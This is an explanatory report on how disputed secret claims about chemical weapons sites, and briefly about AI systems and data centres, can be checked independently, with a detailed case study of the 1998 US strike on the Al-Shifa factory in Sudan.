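# Independent Verification of Disputed Claims About Dangerous Facilities and AI Systems

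## How a secret claim can be checked

Independent verification means that people other than the accuser and the accused find out whether a claim is true. In arms control, international inspectors do most of this work, visiting chemical plants, nuclear sites and former weapons depots under treaties that the host states have joined. Their task is hardest when a government declares a site dangerous but keeps its evidence secret, often because the evidence came from an agent, an intercepted call or a satellite. The public then hears an accusation and a denial, and the building may look much the same whichever is true. In 2025 and 2026, governments and companies made similar statements about AI models and data centres, and also withheld much of the information behind them.

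Much of the difficulty in checking a secret claim comes from dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. The *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the 1997 treaty banning chemical weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention, gives the example of epibatidine, a frog toxin more poisonous than the nerve agent VX. Chemists have synthesised it since the 1990s in the search for new painkillers, but they gave up on it as a drug because a safe dose was too hard to control. A vial of it in a freezer could be left over from that research or intended for a weapon, and a chemical test would give the same result in either case.

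### Four different claims

A government that accuses a pesticide factory of being a nerve agent plant may mean that the factory could make nerve agent, since it has suitable reactors, ventilation and raw materials. Or it may mean that the factory does make it, that someone intends to use the product as a weapon, or that someone already has. Proof of one of these claims is only weak evidence for the others. Equipment and purchase records can show what a plant could make, but many ordinary chemical plants would look suspicious by that test. Residues in drains or soil can show what it made, or what someone once stored there. Evidence of intent, if there is any, comes from orders, budgets, messages and the testimony of people who took part. Use leaves the most evidence, including patients, craters, pieces of munitions and contaminated ground.

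A dangerous-capability claim is a statement that a facility or tool can do serious harm, or that someone is using it to do so. It is not a claim that harm has happened. For example, a test in which an AI model breaks into a simulated company network is evidence of what the model can do, but not evidence that anyone has used it to rob a real company.

Whether a chemical legally counts as a weapon also depends on its purpose. The OPCW's Director-General reminded members in March 2026 that any toxic chemical, whatever its origin, counts as a chemical weapon once someone uses its toxicity to kill or harm people.

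### Sampling, review and disclosure

Outsiders can test a secret claim by collecting their own evidence, having experts examine the accuser's evidence, or getting the accuser to publish it.

Independent sampling requires the least trust in the accuser. Inspectors collect soil, wipes or blood at the site and send them to laboratories. The counterpart for an AI model is third-party evaluation, in which a body other than the developer runs its own tests. A good sample can show that a substance was at a place on the day of collection, but not who put it there or why. A clean result is weaker evidence if the inspectors sampled months after the alleged activity or saw only part of the site.

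In an expert review, specialists with no stake in the dispute read the intelligence, often under a promise of secrecy, and judge whether it supports the conclusion. They don't need access to the site. They can catch a misread photograph, an innocent explanation that nobody considered, or a laboratory method that cannot tell two compounds apart. But they cannot assess evidence that the accuser left out of the file, and people without clearance have to trust their judgment.

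Publishing the evidence lets everyone examine it, including the accused, who may know best where it is wrong. But publication does not make evidence authentic. A photograph without a date or location, or a laboratory result without a record of where the sample came from, is still weak evidence after it is published. A government can also publish only the parts that help its case.

### How inspectors take and test a sample

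The OPCW's detailed sampling rules are a useful standard for judging evidence from elsewhere. Under the treaty annex reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, staff of the host state or the factory take the sample at most inspections while inspectors watch, unless the host has agreed in advance to let the inspectors take it. Investigations of alleged use follow stronger rules, described in the same site's *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*. Inspectors may then collect whatever types and quantities of samples they consider necessary, and the host must also allow control samples from neighbouring ground, which show whether the chemical is simply common in the area.

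Under the procedure in the OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*, inspectors then divide the material into eight portions. They give one to the inspected state, use two for on-site analysis and reserve five for outside laboratories. Leaving a portion with the state makes this a split sample, which is a safeguard because a government that suspects the inspectors of a mistake or of cheating can test its own portion and publish the result.

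The chain of custody, the record of who held a sample from its collection to its analysis, must be unbroken. In good practice, the collectors seal and number each container and sign at every handover, so that a gap in the record or a broken seal will be noticeable. The OPCW's Director-General is responsible for the security of the samples, and laboratories must return any unused material.

The team runs a first analysis on site where possible. Its main instrument, a gas chromatograph coupled to a mass spectrometer, separates a mixture into its components and records their masses. The chemists then compare these with a library of more than 5,000 compounds. The method works on very dilute samples, usually down to parts per million. If the Director-General then approves outside analysis, the treaty requires at least two laboratories to do it.

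Before the samples go out, the OPCW's own laboratory in the Netherlands gives them new codes. According to a slide presentation by Atas, two outside laboratories each receive the real sample, a control known to contain nerve agent, and a blank that contains none. The codes hide which vial is which, so laboratory staff cannot tailor their results. A laboratory that finds nerve agent in the blank has probably contaminated its own equipment, which makes its result for the real sample suspect too. The blank therefore helps the OPCW guard against false positives, in which a laboratory detects something that is not there. If a laboratory misses the agent in the control, its failure to find any in the real sample is not reliable evidence that the sample is clean.

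Only OPCW-designated laboratories may do this work. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, candidates need formal accreditation and must pass regular tests of their analysis, chain of custody and reporting. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* describes a yearly round in which chemists have 15 days to identify any suspect compounds in six samples. A laboratory needs at least two As and a B over its three latest tests, and the OPCW sends no authentic samples to one that loses its standing (OPCW, 2026). The organisation keeps secret which laboratory worked on which case. This shields the chemists from pressure but also prevents outsiders from judging their independence.

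Opinions within the OPCW differ on how far to trust laboratory findings. The OPCW Scientific Advisory Board's *Response to the Director-General's Request to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2016) states that designated laboratories' findings on samples from investigations "will always be scientifically accurate". The OPCW's sampling guide, by contrast, ranks false positives and stray impurities as the biggest challenge, because a wrong detection can have grave political effects. The Board's "always" is a strong word from a body that advises the OPCW, and its assurance covers only work inside the laboratory, where even the best chemist cannot tell whether someone spiked the soil before the inspectors came.

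Evidence of sarin, a nerve agent, can survive a delay in testing. Sarin reacts with moisture to form isopropyl methylphosphonic acid, which slowly breaks down into methylphosphonic acid. Both acids keep a phosphorus-carbon bond that water does not easily break, and finding them with an impurity from the production process indicates sarin. UN investigators found both acids, the impurity and sarin itself in soil from Ghouta, near Damascus, after the attack there in August 2013. The OPCW Scientific Advisory Board still urges prompt analysis because the intact agent is the strongest evidence and may disappear within weeks. Traces can also stick to the walls of a container and escape detection, so a negative result from an old, low-concentration sample proves little.

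In 1998, the United States used soil that an intelligence service had gathered covertly to support its accusation against the Al-Shifa factory in Sudan. Evidence gathered this way seldom comes with a portion for the accused to test, control samples from nearby, or a custody record that outsiders can read.

### Standards of proof

A standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be before a body states a conclusion. The OPCW team that names the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria uses the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which in international inquiries usually means enough reliable and consistent information to persuade a careful person that the event took place. Civil courts commonly use the "balance of probabilities", which means that a claim is more likely true than false. "Clear and convincing evidence" is a higher standard, and a criminal conviction requires proof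 beyond reasonable doubt. Intelligence agencies instead rate their confidence as low, moderate or high, based on the quality of their sources and reasoning.

In January 2026 the Syria team reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people. The OPCW's investigators worked on that single incident from March 2024 to December 2025. In 2013 the UN investigators at Ghouta used stronger wording, "clear and convincing evidence", but concluded only that rockets had carried sarin, because they had no mandate to say who fired them. A finding is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what question the investigators were asked and what standard of proof they used, and failure to meet that standard does not clear the accused.

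The burden of proof can also shift to the accused state. The OPCW's published treaty text gives a state under a challenge inspection both the right and the obligation to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that inspectors may presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. This is reasonable, because a state could otherwise defeat any accusation by refusing access. But states also refuse access to protect military secrets that have nothing to do with the accusation.

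### Who may inspect, and at whose request

Most OPCW inspections are routine visits to sites that governments have declared. In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 at industrial plants in 39 countries. A member that suspects another can ask for an explanation, either directly or through the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, and the suspected state has ten days to answer. The member can also request an investigation of alleged chemical weapons use, or demand a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to any place on the other member's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's staff cannot start any of these three procedures themselves, as the Director-General told members in March 2026 when they raised the allegations about Sudan.

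On paper, the challenge inspection is the most powerful of these tools. The accusing state names the site and must supply "all appropriate information" behind its concern. The accused state learns of the request at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires a three-quarters majority of all its members, or 31 votes. Neither the accusing state nor the accused state takes part in the decision.

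A host cannot lawfully refuse a challenge inspection, but it can delay the visit and limit its scope. Under the rules in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the host may dispute the site's boundary and keep inspectors outside for up to 108 hours after they enter the country. Meanwhile, the inspectors watch the exits and may inspect departing lorries, but not private cars or the people in them. Once inside, they work under "managed access", which lets the host cover equipment, log off computers and limit how many buildings the inspectors may select. The host may also restrict chemical analysis to the presence or absence of substances on the treaty's lists and their breakdown products, which would leave out chlorine. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the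 complaint.

Inspectors can lose evidence through delay even when the host government cooperates. In August 2025 an OPCW team began discussing 75 undeclared gas cylinders with the Syrian authorities. When the team reached the military base near Aleppo to examine them in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders had been removed a month earlier and had reportedly ended up at a scrapyard.

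No state has used the challenge inspection. Trapp and Tang (2021), in *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance*, attribute this mainly to politics. A request openly accuses another state of breaking the treaty, and some governments regard it as a last resort. It can lead to votes in an organisation that prefers consensus, and possibly to sanctions. The accuser also takes a risk, because the Council reviews whether it abused its right to request an inspection and may consider charging it for the inspection. No state had used formal clarification through the Council either when Trapp and Tang wrote, but some members have since requested it over Sudan, as The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026) reports.

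Governments have preferred less confrontational methods. After the nerve agent attack on Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, Britain accused Russia in the Council but asked the OPCW only for technical help in confirming the poison's identity. In Syria, the Director-General negotiated a Fact-Finding Mission with the government. The mission could establish whether toxic chemicals had been used as weapons, but not who had used them. The power to name perpetrators came later, and only for Syria. Trapp and Tang describe how cooperation weakened over time and how Russia criticized the mission for departing from the treaty's standard procedures, though the war had made those departures necessary. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have demanded a challenge inspection in April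 2018 instead of launching air strikes. They had the legal right to do so, but it is less clear whether inspectors could have worked safely during the war.

Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can initiate checks themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Carnegie Moscow Center's *Uncovering the Undeclared* (2017) notes that the agency has focused increasingly on undeclared activity since the 1990s. If a government's information is inadequate, the IAEA can request a special inspection at additional places. The state must agree, though the agency's Board of Governors can declare access essential and urgent. North Korea refused such a request in 1993, and the Board reported the country to the UN Security Council. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors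 visit more locations, generally at a day's notice.

The UN Secretary-General has a separate mechanism for investigating the alleged use of chemical, biological and toxin weapons. Any UN member can bring him an allegation. He has no permanent inspectorate, so he relies on experts and laboratories that governments nominate. His teams need the host country's consent to enter. When an allegation involves a state outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW must cooperate with him and lend its resources if he asks. OPCW experts worked at Ghouta under this arrangement before Syria had joined the convention. The mechanism covers only the use of weapons, so a government that suspects a secret weapons factory cannot have it searched this way.

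The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but created no inspectorate, and negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain what data the system would examine, who would supply them or who would run it. Software can sort through declarations, purchases and publications, but it cannot collect samples inside a closed laboratory, and the convention gives nobody the right to collect them.

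No international inspectorate covers AI either. Baker and colleagues divide the problem as a nuclear inspector might, into checking that the owner has described the declared uses of AI chips accurately and checking that there are no undeclared uses. They propose six largely independent methods for verifying computing that uses thousands of chips over several months. The three hardware methods use security features in the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage. The methods that rely on people could start soon, with uncertain results. A determined state could probably get round the hardware until engineers have built much better versions and tested them by attacking them. Even with a working system, proof that a model scored below some limit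 on a test would not show that the test measured the danger.

### Why states withhold the evidence

A government that wants inspectors to act usually has to tell them what it knows, which can compromise its sources. If it publishes an intercepted call, the speakers change their telephones, and if it publishes a document that only six people had seen, it may expose an agent. The rules on challenge inspections increase this risk because the accused state receives the request.

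Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that states often want to reveal other countries' violations but hold back for fear of exposing their sources and methods. Their remedy is for governments to pass intelligence in confidence to an international body, whose inspectors analyse it and act on it without revealing where it came from. Using new data on intelligence disclosures and all known cases of nuclear proliferation, they found that member states shared more intelligence after the IAEA became better at protecting it, and that undeclared nuclear facilities declined. The size of the effect is uncertain because proliferation cases are few and the agency gained wider inspection rights in the same period.

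Confidential sharing also has drawbacks. States that supply intelligence gain quiet influence over the inspectors, and secrecy conflicts with an international body's commitment to openness. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, sees risks for both intelligence services and inspectors but considers the exchange critical to effective verification. The public still cannot read the evidence, but it gets a second opinion from inspectors who have read it and can visit the site if the treaty allows.

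A government that could prove a violation may keep quiet to protect the rules as well as its sources. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicity can damage the rules by showing how many states break them and by making each violation look more threatening to the neighbours. A confidential channel helps only if somebody uses it. In November 2026 the OPCW's Director-General was still asking members for evidence on Sudan, in confidence if need be, and The National quotes her as saying that no detailed information had arrived.

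## The Al-Shifa factory in Sudan, 1998

On 7 August 1998, bombs at the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania killed 224 people and injured about 5,000. US intelligence traced the attacks to al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's terrorist network. On 20 August, the US Navy fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan and at Al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum. The missiles destroyed the factory, killed one employee and injured eleven others.

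President Bill Clinton told Americans that day that the factory had links to bin Laden's network and helped to produce materials for chemical weapons. In a radio address two days later he said that it "was producing an ingredient essential for nerve gas". He was claiming that the factory made the ingredient, not only that it could, and the physical evidence was a bag of soil from outside the factory. Griffith (2010), a federal appeals judge, later presented Clinton's statements alongside the owner's denials in *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America*.

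### How the factory became a target

According to the 9/11 Commission, US officials considered two sites in Sudan, the factory and a tannery that they believed bin Laden owned. Clinton removed the tannery from the list because destroying it would kill uninvolved people without doing bin Laden much harm. The factory stayed on the list because intelligence reports described it as making a nerve gas precursor with bin Laden's money, and officials feared that he would use the gas in a later attack.

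The CIA reported that soil from near the factory contained EMPTA, a precursor of the nerve agent VX. On 5 August, two days before the embassy bombings, the staff of Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, wrote that bin Laden had invested in VX production at a Sudanese plant and "almost certainly" had access to the product. Senior State Department officials believed they had received a similar verdict independently, but the Commission concluded that they and Clarke's staff were probably relying on the same report.

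Some officials had doubts before the strike. Mary McCarthy, who oversaw intelligence programmes at the National Security Council, warned the national security adviser, Samuel Berger, that the government would need "much better intelligence on this facility" before it considered any options. She also called the factory's link to bin Laden rather uncertain. Attorney General Janet Reno worried about attacking two Muslim countries at once and later said that the premise "kept shifting". All of Clinton's principal advisers still agreed to the strike.

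The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that earlier public suspicions about Sudan had concerned mustard gas, a much less deadly weapon than VX, and that Al-Shifa was not among the sites named. The United States had little reliable information from inside the country because it had withdrawn its diplomats and spies more than two years earlier. In January 1996 the CIA retracted over 100 reports about threats to Americans in Sudan because it judged that an outside source had fabricated them, according to Whitfield (1998). *Disturbing New Details in Aftermath of U.S. Embassy Bombings* is a speech by a Republican congressman that drew on The New York Times for this account. The retracted reports did not concern the factory, but they are a reason for caution about other human sources on Sudan from the same years.

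### The soil sample

A CIA operative collected the soil outside the factory, reportedly two months before the strike, and a laboratory analysed it about a month after that. This timing comes from *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999), an article in the trade magazine Chemical & Engineering News. The government released no laboratory report, so outside chemists could not see how much EMPTA the laboratory had found, by what method, or whether it had also found the compound that EMPTA decays into.

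The fullest defence of the evidence came from Daniel Benjamin and Steven Simon, who had been on the National Security Council staff at the time. Writing in The New York Review of Books in December 2001, they reported that the CIA had ruled out an accident and concluded that only VX production could explain the quantity of EMPTA in the soil. They conceded that a lone operative with a bag of soil would struggle to prove that nobody had tampered with it, but thought it unrealistic to expect a courtroom chain of custody from a secret operation. They were right about that, but the result still deserves less weight without a custody record, even if keeping one was impractical.

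Paul Pillar, a former deputy chief of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, wrote in a 2001 book that samples from other suspicious sites in Sudan did not contain EMPTA. This counts in the CIA's favour because those samples served as rough controls. If EMPTA had contaminated the laboratory's equipment throughout, or if the laboratory's method could not distinguish EMPTA from some common ingredient of Sudanese soil, the other samples would probably have tested positive too. But they do not rule out a mix-up that affected only the Al-Shifa sample.

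### What became of the US claims

On the day of the strike, a senior intelligence official told reporters that the factory made a precursor "unique to the production of VX". The OPCW said soon afterwards that the chemical, EMPTA, had possible legitimate uses, such as making fungicides and antibiotics, and the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts EMPTA but does not ban it. The CIA replied that EMPTA had no commercial use anywhere in the world. The OPCW and the CIA could both be right, because researchers had patented processes that use EMPTA but nobody has identified a product that contains it. An innocent source was therefore possible but not very likely.

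The more serious weakness was the inference from the soil sample to the factory's role. Benjamin and Simon acknowledged that officials had first described Al-Shifa as involved in producing chemical weapons when the intelligence demonstrated only the presence of EMPTA. Pillar wrote that the intelligence did not show what role, if any, the factory had played in a VX programme, whether in production, storage or occasional shipment. Michael Barletta, a researcher at the Monterey Institute's Center for Nonproliferation Studies, made the same point in a study in the autumn of 1998. Someone could have stored EMPTA near the factory or driven it past. Barletta found no evidence that Al-Shifa had ever helped make chemical weapons, and found many of the initial US allegations to be wrong. Sudan's ambassador forwarded the study to the UN Secretary-General with the *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from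 the Permanent Representative of the Sudan* (United Nations, 1998).

**Medicines.** The intelligence official also told reporters that the United States had no evidence that the factory sold commercial products. But Al-Shifa was reportedly the largest of six pharmaceutical plants in Khartoum. Barletta, relying on press accounts, wrote that it employed more than 300 people, supplied 50 to 60% of Sudan's pharmaceutical needs, and made dozens of products, including malaria drugs and a treatment for parasites in livestock. According to Benjamin and Simon, the CIA knew that Al-Shifa made medicines, but the information never reached Berger or the cabinet, so the people who chose the target did not know this. The mistake did not disprove the accusation, because a drug factory can also hide weapons work.

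US officials changed their account of the factory's ties to bin Laden several times. On 20 August, Defense Secretary William Cohen said that bin Laden had some financial interest in the factory. The same day, the intelligence official described a looser connection, saying that bin Laden had given money to Sudan's military industry, which the US government believed included the factory. Three days later, Berger spoke of "key financial help for the plant". By then officials had learned that a Sudanese businessman, Salah Idris, owned the factory, and anonymous officials began describing him to reporters as bin Laden's front man or business partner.

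The Treasury froze Idris's assets. He sued, and several months later the Treasury released them. Officials said they were unwilling to disclose further intelligence in court. Their explanation is plausible, but as a result no judge ever examined the alleged connection. Idris hired Kroll, a private investigations firm. *No evidence of chemical weapons at Sudan factory targeted by US* (McLaughlin, 1999), published by the World Socialist Web Site, a partisan outlet, reports that Kroll found he had dealings with Sudan's state-owned Military Industrial Corporation through other companies, but found no link between that corporation and Al-Shifa, and none to bin Laden. Kroll was working for an interested party, so its finding is not independent either. By 2004 Cohen was describing the links between bin Laden and the factory as "indirect".

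**Links to Iraq.** Within days of the strike, anonymous officials were suggesting that Iraq had used the factory to make chemical weapons, a change of explanation that Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Changes Explanation of Sudan Bombing* noted at the time. The suspicion had some basis. Iraq's was the only VX programme that experts had connected with EMPTA, and US officials reported contacts between Iraqi weapons scientists and Al-Shifa. David Kay, a former UN weapons inspector, thought that Iraq might have helped to build the factory, but he presented this as what most people suspected. The documented link was a $199,000 contract to supply Iraq with veterinary medicine under the UN's oil-for-food programme, a trade that Sudan's ambassador in Washington called legal, according to The Irish Times' *The etiquette of killing Osama bin Laden*. The United States published no evidence that the contacts with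 Iraq had concerned weapons.

In his 2004 testimony, *Statement of William S. Cohen*, Cohen described "extraordinary security" during the factory's construction, including surface-to-air missiles. Tom Carnaffin, a British engineer who worked there as a technical manager during construction, said that the site was neither secret nor heavily guarded. Kroll later found only the security expected at any chemical plant, and visitors reported moving around the site freely. Cohen and Carnaffin were describing the same period, between 1992 and 1996, and cannot both be right unless the missiles stood somewhere that Carnaffin did not connect with the factory. Satellite photographs might have resolved the disagreement, but the US government did not release any that showed missiles there.

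### Requests for an outside check

Sudan asked the UN Security Council to send inspectors to the ruins. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States opposed an inspection and refused to let an independent laboratory analyse the soil. Opposition groups had for years accused the Sudanese government of storing or making chemical weapons at other sites, and Human Rights Watch thought that these accusations, together with the US claims, called for an international investigation. It reported that the Council did not take up Sudan's request, and that the Sudanese government later seemed to drop it as it sought better relations with other governments.

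No existing procedure allowed an international investigation of the factory without a Security Council decision. Sudan had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so no member could demand a challenge inspection there, and the UN Secretary-General could investigate only the use of chemical weapons. Former President Jimmy Carter asked for a congressional investigation in September 1998.

The US government had good reason not to propose an inspection before the strike, because Sudan would have had time to empty the building, but that reason no longer applied afterwards. By 24 August the government had told reporters about the soil sample, so the operative was already at risk. Letting a second laboratory test some of the same soil would have revealed little more about how the CIA had obtained it. The refusal is therefore harder to justify as protection of a source than the initial secrecy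 was.

After the strike, analysts at the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research renewed their earlier doubts. James Risen reported in The New York Times that they told their chief, Phyllis Oakley, that the CIA's evidence was inadequate. She asked them to check for intelligence they had not seen, and they quickly learned there was none. At a meeting, her senior aides reached a consensus that the case tying Al-Shifa to bin Laden or to chemical weapons was weak. The analysts had security clearance and no stake in defending the factory's owner, so their opinion is better evidence than the public arguments between Idris's lawyers and the White House, even though it came from within the accusing government and reached the public only through a newspaper.

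### The owner's soil study

In September 1998 Idris commissioned a chemical study of the site. Thomas Tullius, who chaired the chemistry department at Boston University, oversaw it. Collectors took samples at 13 locations, including a septic tank that had survived the missiles and gathered chemical waste from the whole factory. European laboratories tested the samples for EMPTA, for 25 pesticides from a related chemical family, and for EMPA, the first compound EMPTA breaks down into.

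Before relying on a negative result, the chemists had to know how long EMPTA would last in that soil. Rouhi describes how one laboratory added known amounts of EMPTA to soil from Sudan and measured how much could be recovered. Much of the EMPTA had broken down after one day, and after five days the chemists could recover less than 2%. Failing to find EMPTA in the autumn would therefore have been almost no evidence that it had never been there.

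The study's value depends on EMPA, which is much harder to break down. No one had tracked EMPA in Sudanese soil over a period of years, so Rouhi relied on a comparison with a Kurdish village in northern Iraq. Scientists at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, had tested soil there four years after a chemical attack and found the first breakdown product of sarin at 6 to 200 parts per billion. Human Rights Watch reported that the scientists had never before detected a nerve agent's breakdown products in soil. Because the sarin product closely resembles EMPA, Rouhi thought it reasonable to expect EMPA to last about as long. None of the samples from Al-Shifa contained any EMPTA or EMPA.

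The rapid decay also bears on the CIA's sample. If EMPTA kept disappearing at the rate in the experiment, less than one part in ten billion would remain after 30 days (0.02 to the sixth power). Real decay is seldom so regular, and cold or dry storage could have preserved the chemical after the operative collected it, but not while it was on the ground. If the CIA's result was correct and not a laboratory error, the EMPTA had probably reached that spot only a short time before the operative did, or in a very large quantity. This would fit a factory that was handling EMPTA in the summer of 1998, but also a passing spill or a planted sample.

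In a March 2002 reply to a critic in The New York Review of Books, Benjamin listed reasons to distrust the owner's study. The owner, who was suing the United States, had paid for it. The investigators worked months after the strike, when firefighters' hoses and seasonal rain had repeatedly washed the site. Tullius had never gone to Sudan, and he had not published his findings, so other chemists could assess them only from his remarks to reporters.

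These objections weaken the study, but it still counts as evidence. Water could have carried EMPA out of open ground, but it less convincingly explains a clean result from an intact septic tank. The lack of publication matters more, because without detection limits nobody can say how much EMPA the laboratories could have missed. The Kurdish comparison is also limited, because a chemical weapons attack may leave much more residue than a small leak, and traces of a leak might not last as long.

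The results count most heavily against regular production of EMPTA inside the factory, which Clinton had alleged, and much less against brief storage or a delivery nearby. Sealed containers might have passed through the factory without leaving a trace. The chemists' samples came from the site, but the CIA's soil came from a spot outside it that the government did not identify, so the chemists could not repeat the original test. The owner also controlled the site for weeks before the sampling, and no outsider guarded the evidence.

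Idris's lawyer, Mark MacDougall, said that the White House, the National Security Council and the Justice, Treasury and Defense departments would not look at the material. McLaughlin also reported that National Security Council officials repeatedly refused to let independent analysts verify the government's evidence. Neither side had therefore tested the other's laboratory result.

### What a second laboratory could have settled

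A calculation with invented numbers, not estimates for Al-Shifa, illustrates how useful a second test of the CIA's soil sample might have been.

Suppose inspectors suspect 8,000 factories of handling a banned chemical, and 5% of them, or 400, really do. A laboratory tests soil from all 8,000. It detects the chemical at 90% of the 400, which gives 360 correct positives. It also wrongly reports the chemical at 5% of the other 7,600, which gives 380 false positives. So of the 740 factories with a positive result, only 360, or about 49%, handle the chemical. The test is fairly accurate, but false positives outnumber correct ones because far more of the factories don't handle the chemical.

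A second laboratory, whose errors are independent of the first's, then tests the soil from those 740 factories. It confirms 90% of the 360 correct positives, or 324, and repeats the mistake for 5% of the 380 false positives, or 19. After two positive results, the chance that a factory is guilty is 324 out of 343, or about 94%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The initial odds of guilt are 1 to 19. A positive result is 18 times as likely at a guilty factory as at an innocent one (90% divided by 5%), so one positive raises the odds to 18 to 19, and a second raises them to 324 to 19.

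This improvement depends on where the errors come from. Suppose that the first laboratory made no mistakes, and that all 380 wrong results came from soil that contained the chemical but had no connection with the factory, because someone planted the chemical, mislabelled the sample or dug in the wrong place. The second laboratory will also find the chemical in 90% of those samples, or 342. The chance of guilt after two positive results is then 324 out of 666, which is still 49%. The second laboratory's analysis is correct, but it adds no information about the factory.

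Even a small risk of this kind limits what laboratory tests can establish. If the original example includes a 1% chance that the sample from an innocent factory contains the chemical for one of these reasons, two positive results give a probability of about 80% instead of 94%. However many laboratories agree, the probability cannot rise above about 84%, because repeated testing removes the laboratories' errors but cannot correct a bad sample. Only new soil, collected by different people with a proper custody record, could raise it further.

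For Al-Shifa, a second laboratory could have checked whether the first had misidentified the compound or contaminated the sample, but not where the operative had collected it. Similarly, the White House and the State Department had probably relied on the same report from human sources, in which case neither one's account could corroborate the other's.

### The officials' defence

Clinton, Vice President Al Gore, Berger, Clarke and CIA director George Tenet told the 9/11 Commission that their judgment had been right, citing the soil sample. Critics had accused Clinton of ordering the strike to distract the public from the Monica Lewinsky scandal. His aides testified that they had based their advice solely on national security, and the Commission found no reason to doubt them. But it wrote that "no independent evidence has emerged to corroborate the CIA's assessment".

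In his testimony, Cohen gave the best short version of the case for the strike. He described the soil as one of several pieces of evidence that supported each other. The others were reports from human sources, the suspected links to bin Laden and Iraq, and the security during construction. Senior intelligence officials had told the cabinet that "it never gets better than this" for a target this difficult. Cohen still thought in 2004 that destroying the factory had been the right decision. His argument depends largely on whether the pieces of evidence were independent of each other, and the government never disclosed enough for outsiders to tell.

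The officials also faced a real threat. The CIA had credible information that al-Qaeda was close to carrying out other attacks, and later that month Albanian police and US intelligence broke up a plot against the US embassy in Tirana. Bin Laden had reportedly talked of wanting at least 10,000 casualties. Berger told the Commission that he had imagined deciding against the strike and then seeing nerve gas released in the New York subway two weeks later. When failing to act could cost thousands of lives, a government may reasonably act on a much lower probability than a court would require. Eric Reeves, the critic Benjamin was answering, thought the United States had needed compelling evidence that it could share with the world before attacking a factory in a foreign capital. Benjamin replied that such evidence might never have become available.

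Berger's reasoning is a good argument for acting under uncertainty, but it does not justify presenting uncertain evidence as knowledge. Officials could have told the public that they had a serious suspicion and had chosen not to take the risk. Instead, the intelligence official told reporters that "we know with high confidence" that the factory was making the precursor. Acting on a mistaken suspicion could also do serious harm, since the strike destroyed a major source of medicine in a poor country. Werner Daum, the German ambassador in Khartoum at the time, later called several tens of thousands of deaths from the resulting shortages a "reasonable guess", though this figure was not based on a count. The United States did not offer to replace the lost medicines, which Benjamin and Simon considered a mistake.

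Benjamin and Simon also cited testimony from a 2001 trial as partial support for the US claims. Jamal al-Fadl, a former member of al-Qaeda, testified that he had visited a building in Hilat Koko, another part of Khartoum, where al-Qaeda was helping the Sudanese government make chemical weapons. Benjamin and Simon admitted that this meant the US might have struck the wrong building, but they thought it most plausible that both sites had been involved. The testimony is weak evidence about Al-Shifa because al-Fadl was repeating what companions had told him, and he dated the visit to 1993 or early 1994, more than three years before the factory opened.

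In the spring of 2000, Clinton read that the CIA had disciplined staff for the mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and he asked whether the agency had also picked the wrong target in Sudan. Clarke and McCarthy (2000) sent Berger a reply for the President, *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target*, which set out the evidence behind the decision. The staff's review upheld the CIA's assessment. McCarthy's signature carries some weight because she had urged caution in 1998, but Clarke's office had promoted the original claim, so the reviewers had taken part in the decision they were reviewing.

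### Why the courts would not decide

Idris and his company tried to have the accusation tested in court. They first asked the Court of Federal Claims for $50 million in compensation. The court dismissed the case in 2003, ruling that the owner of an enemy military target has no right to payment, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal. In a separate suit, they asked a court to declare that officials had defamed them and to order the government to retract its statements.

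In 2010 all nine judges of a federal appeals court in Washington agreed to dismiss the second suit, though four did so on different legal grounds. Griffith's majority opinion applied the political question doctrine, under which courts leave certain decisions to the President and Congress. A court could not rule on defamation without deciding whether the statements about the factory were false. But those statements were also the President's reasons for attacking, so the court would have been ruling on whether the attack was justified. The majority also said it had no legal standard for deciding how certain a President must be of intelligence before using force.

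Idris's lawyers argued that the later accusations against him were a separate matter, because the government had not known that he owned the factory when it fired the missiles. The majority disagreed, saying that officials had only added detail to the link with bin Laden that Clinton had alleged from the start. The lawyers also pointed out that courts review the government's evidence when it detains someone as an enemy or seizes property it says belongs to a terrorist. Griffith answered that the Constitution gives judges a role in those cases but not in the choice of a missile target. Idris could therefore challenge the freezing of his bank accounts in court, but not the destruction of his factory.

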